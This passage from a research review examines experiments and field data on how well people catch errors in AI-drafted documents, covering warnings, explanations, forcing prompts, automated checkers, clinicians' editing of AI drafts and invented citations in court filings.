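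Vicente and Matute recommend stating an error rate instead of an accuracy rate. The averages in their first experiment are consistent with this advice, but the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning helped people once the AI was off. At that stage, unwarned people did significantly worse than the unassisted group, while warned people did not. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

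The warning made little difference. Across all 60 samples, people who used the AI made about 3.8 errors each with the warning and 3.9 without it, compared with about 1.9 for people who worked unassisted. The AI prevented some mistakes on samples it got right, but caused more than it prevented.

Knowing the error rate was not enough to stop people from following bad advice either. In the first experiment, participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its bad advice most often.

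These results transfer poorly to editing. The samples were so easy that unassisted people got nearly all of them right, and everything they needed was in the picture. An editor who takes a warning seriously still has to work out which of a hundred statements to doubt, then spend time looking up a dose or a court case. A warning might therefore help editors less, though it might also help them more, because a suspicious editor can consult a source.

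Labelling something as AI-produced can have the opposite effect from a warning. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a pupil's exercise. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who were told that a colleague had given it chose marks 1.4 points from the fair one, compared with 1.6 points for those told that AI had. Adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, this gap from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

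The teachers left the AI grader's harsh marks in place even though they rated it less favourably than the human grader. Those who thought more highly of its ability deferred to it more.

### Explaining how the assistant works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people supervise an AI system better when they understand it. The 48 participants had little experience of AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job.

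The assistant suggested up to five ways to continue a sentence, and the researchers had it put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

| | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted error | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The result in the second row is statistically significant, but the result in the first is not. Someone who chose suggestions at random would have taken a flawed one about 40% of the time, so both groups avoided most of the errors. Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, also found significantly more mistakes per word in the finished letters of people who had seen the explanation, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

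People who had seen the explanation found the assistant somewhat easier to use, but they didn't accept a clearly larger share of its suggestions or edit them less. Two researchers who graded the letters found no difference in relevance, flow or tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made people trust the assistant too much, but these results are weak evidence for that.

The differences in accepted errors may have more ordinary explanations. Two-thirds of the people with the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those with the long one. Neither difference was statistically significant once the analysis accounted for native language. The long video may also have left people more tired.

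The pilot, with eight participants, had the opposite result. Flawed suggestions made up 22% of those accepted by people who saw the short video and 11% of those accepted by people who saw the long one. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but the result reversed in the main study of 48, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone stops explaining AI tools to their users. The experiment is evidence against assuming that an explanation will make people catch more errors. It provides little evidence about false statements, which a writer can't spot by reading carefully for grammar.

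### Prompts that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step people must complete before they can accept a machine's output, such as answering a question about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two such steps among 214 people who reviewed AI plans and the drafts based on them.

Participants got one of two prompts, both or neither. The first asked them what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan, and the second asked which step mattered most and what would happen if it failed. In three of the five tasks, the researchers planted a fault in the plan that carried over into the draft. The faults were a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a revision of meeting minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary. The researchers read each participant's written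 comments to see whether the participant had noticed the fault.

People who got the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who got the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that either question works better than no prompt.

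The prompts did not measurably increase participants' overall reported workload. Participants found the question about assumptions less demanding than the two prompts together, but rated the combination more helpful.

The paper's figures for accuracy contradict each other. In the raw results, people given the question about assumptions were right most often. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, they were right least often, at 33% compared with 52% for people with no prompt. The adjusted results also reverse which drafts were easier to judge, with faulty drafts easier than sound ones. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted figures were rates of wrong answers, in which case they would favour the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve the contradiction, so the prompt's effect on accuracy remains uncertain.

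Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such prompts might help. Several had gone straight to the draft, and the questions led them back to steps of the plan and source material they had skipped. An editor needs to reread the source to find most false statements. A prompt about each statement may work better than one about the plan, since the American students who had to justify every decision rejected far more flawed suggestions than those who didn't. But a discharge letter may contain dozens of statements, and justifying the decision to keep each one might take a doctor as long as writing the letter from scratch.

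### Highlighting and automated checkers

Highlighting helps most when it marks the right passages. In the CT pilot, highlights drew attention to invented findings but not to missing ones, and the boxes in the letter-search experiments had the same weakness. Matzen and colleagues partly remedied it in those experiments by telling participants that screens without a target mattered most, which led people to find more of the targets that the AI had failed to mark. Software that highlights doubtful sentences could similarly remind editors to check the rest.

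An automated checker can search a draft for errors before the editor reads it. The one in *To Err Is Human* found 67% of planted mistakes in mathematics but only 56% of those in ordinary text.

Suppose a checker flags 60% of a draft's errors, and an editor who would catch 40% alone corrects everything it flags. If the editor still catches 40% of the other errors, 76% are removed in total. If the editor relies on the checker and catches none of the rest, 60% are removed, which is still better than the editor alone. With a checker that flags only 20% of the errors, the same reliance would do harm, because only 20% would be removed instead of the 40% the editor would catch alone.

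*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models checking AI-written clinical notes are poor at noticing omissions. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and several votes per note. Each changed how readily the models flagged notes, but none made them good enough at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

Doctors don't seem to share this weakness. According to the same paper, the doctors in the Baltimore–Washington experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The comparison is rough because it rests on only four faulty drafts. It suggests using the checker to find false statements and telling the editor to concentrate on omissions, but only an experiment comparing editors with and without the checker could show whether that leaves fewer errors in the final document.

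## Evidence from AI drafts in everyday use

Records of everyday use show that professionals sometimes pass on errors from AI drafts, as they do in the experiments. They also show that people at work can ignore a draft they don't like, a safeguard that most experiments remove. None of the records shows how many errors the same people would have made without AI.

### Choosing which drafts to use

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford from October 2024 to January 2025. Clinicians used about one draft in twelve.

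| | Used drafts | Discarded drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drafts | 132 | 1,438 |
| Detected errors | 36 | 989 |
| Errors per draft | 0.27 | 0.69 |

In the formula D(1 − s) + a > w, choosing among drafts lowers D, the number of errors in the draft, before editing begins. The average across all drafts was 0.65 errors, so an experiment that assigned drafts at random would give editors more than twice as many errors as these clinicians took on.

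Clinicians also discarded at least 1,131 drafts with no detected error, perhaps because many found them too long or preferred to write their own. Easy questions could explain part of the gap too, if they lead to better drafts and make clinicians more willing to use the drafts.

The clinicians seem to have been best at avoiding drafts with obvious faults. Used drafts were less likely to answer only part of the question, lack empathy or contain another patient's data. Some subtle omissions, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in used drafts. But the largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, which is at most one or two of the 132 drafts and could easily be chance.

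An AI pipeline detected the errors by giving a language model the patient's message, the draft, information from the patient's record and up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. The model labelled any errors using a list of 59 types. A physician checked 100 of the drafts and disagreed with 56% of the pipeline's labels. The pipeline had found 58% of the errors the physician found.

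The pipeline flagged 36 of those 100 drafts and the physician flagged 57, so at least 21 of the 64 drafts it passed contained an error. If those 64 were typical, the pipeline missed more faulty drafts in the full sample than it found. The figures of 0.27 and 0.69 are therefore poor estimates of how many errors the drafts contained. The gap between them is more reliable, but only if the pipeline detected errors equally well in both groups. It may not have, because it tended to miss faults in clinical reasoning, which busy clinicians may also overlook when they choose a draft.

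The study also counted errors in the drafts, not in the replies patients received. Clinicians may have corrected all 36 errors in the drafts they used, or none.

### What clinicians change

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts of 200 visit notes with the versions that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, finalised. Most changes concerned clinical facts. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%, while only 7% involved style changes. One clinician changed the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to "500 mg".

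Reassuringly, this suggests that clinicians spend their limited editing time on the content that matters most. But the sample included only notes that somebody had edited, and the researchers did not look for remaining errors. Some changes added detail instead of correcting a mistake, as when "cramping" became "cramping at night".

### A study that inferred editing from differences in text

According to a July 2026 Dartmouth press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than they would need to write their own. The release describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-message conversations, but the underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not measure editing time, and no clinician in the study edited a draft.

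The clinicians wrote their replies between 2020 and 2024, without these drafts. The researchers later had language models draft replies and used an AI judge to compare those drafts with the clinicians' replies. They used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data and a few hundred messages for the main tests.

By the judge's measure, drafts from the best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of the clinician's reply, and 20% of the draft matched something in that reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combined these figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpreted as a 26% reduction in editing. The test used 100 partly invented messages, with replies that paid clinicians wrote for the study.

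This interpretation assumes that clinicians would edit the draft until it contained what they would have written themselves, but the oncologists in the Boston experiment stayed close to the draft. The Dartmouth method therefore probably overestimates how much clinicians would edit. It also can't separate errors from differences of opinion. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, that reply scored 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini.

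The study is more useful as a source of realistic examples of what AI drafts leave out. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small language models without special instructions did so in 2%. Experimenters who want to plant realistic errors could include drafts that give advice where a question should come first.

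Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote the paper, says in the press release that colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if doctors need to edit less than 30% of it. The Dartmouth team leaves measuring actual editing time to future work.

### How often clinicians say they check

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for clinical documents at least once a week. These users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the outputs line by line before adding them to a patient's record.

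Even if the answers are accurate, the remaining 30% matters a great deal. In the invented discharge-letter example, editors had to catch 70% of the errors to do as well as doctors writing alone. Doctors who checked only 70% of their letters would have to catch every error in those letters to reach 70% overall. If they caught 40% of the errors in the letters they checked, they would catch only 28% overall.

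The clinicians may well check fewer documents than they reported. Few people keep track of how many they check, and clinicians have a reason not to admit that they put unread text in medical records. About 60% of the people the researchers invited are also missing from the analysis, and they may check less.

Thirty-six of the 56 users (64%) said they had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. This shows that serious errors occur in ordinary use, but not how often, because a user who saw one error counts the same as a user who saw many. The figure also excludes errors the users didn't notice.

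People who trusted AI more said they checked a smaller share of its output. The over-trust model predicts this, but the survey can't show which came first. Checking less could also lead people to trust the AI more, because they find fewer errors.

### Invented citations in court

Court decisions show more clearly that faulty AI text can pass professional review. The ABA Journal describes a 2025 case in which lawyers at K&L Gates submitted a ten-page brief. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. Wilner, who was reviewing the brief for the court, emailed the lawyers about two incorrect citations. They removed those two and refiled the brief with other AI errors still in it.

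The email was a much stronger warning than the general notices in most experiments, because it identified actual errors in the document. But the lawyers did not know that AI had produced the outline for the brief, so they may have taken the two bad citations for isolated mistakes.

Large firms with formal checks can also miss AI errors. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy court in April 2026 for a motion containing AI hallucinations. The firm admitted that its standard review process had missed them, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

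In other cases nobody checked the draft, and teaching lawyers to proofread better would not prevent that. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one lawyer's brief. The lawyer never explained how she had verified the brief, and Chief Judge Elrod (2026) concluded that she had taken no steps to do so.

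Elrod also writes that AI now often attributes false quotations or legal claims to real cases instead of inventing cases, and that these errors are harder to recognise.

### Why the number of cases gives no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of such decisions. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The list generally covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), so it leaves out invented citations that no court noticed.

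The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, but delays in finding cases may also explain part of the fall. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, so the count for recent quarters will probably grow too.

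Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed the American cases up to October 2025 and found 114 involving lawyers and 160 involving people who represented themselves. Of the law firms involved, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings small firms produce, so this figure doesn't show that they check less carefully.

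The failure rate of professional review can't be calculated because nobody knows how many AI-drafted filings lawyers have reviewed, or how many still contained invented material afterwards, whether or not a court noticed. If 1,000 reviewed filings contained invented citations, the rate would be 1% for 100,000 reviewed drafts but 0.01% for ten million.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. Charlotin, who offers software for checking citations, doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". That may be right relative to the courts' total workload, but Clio's rate doesn't measure a lawyer's risk in editing an AI brief, because its denominator includes every case in which nobody used AI.

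### Looking for a baseline in past documents

Documents from before generative AI give a rough idea of how often invented citations appear when people write unaided. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that such citations were extremely rare then. Most of the invented cases now reaching courts would therefore probably not have appeared if people had written without AI.

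Lawyers also make other mistakes when they write without AI. Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker on federal appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021 and found more than ten citation typos that the lawyers had missed. One brief cited volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. AI could reduce typos like this while adding invented cases, and Charlotin's database would record only the invented cases. In the trial that counted hallucinations, law students working without AI also left four in their work.

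Liu and colleagues also measured how often errors occur in the drafts themselves. They gave about 100 legal drafting requests to each of eight free versions of ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, the worst of the recent versions they describe, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a draft brief with 27 citations would contain about 1.8 hallucinated ones. Stronger models have since come out, but experimenters can use measurements like this to plant a realistic number of errors in test drafts.

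*AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues measured the share containing fabricated references. The share rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, an increase of roughly one paper in every 300.

The audit could not identify AI-assisted papers, so the rate of fabricated references among them could be much higher than the overall rate. Fraudulent papers may also account for some of the rise. The audit looked only for fabricated references, so it can't show whether papers now contain more errors overall.

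Neither of the two large collections of patient messages allows a comparison with unassisted writing on its own. Stanford's has AI drafts and the replies clinicians sent after receiving them, but no replies from clinicians who never had a draft. In Dartmouth's, clinicians wrote all the replies without these AI drafts. Comparing the two hospitals would not isolate the effect of the drafts, because their patients and clinicians also differ.
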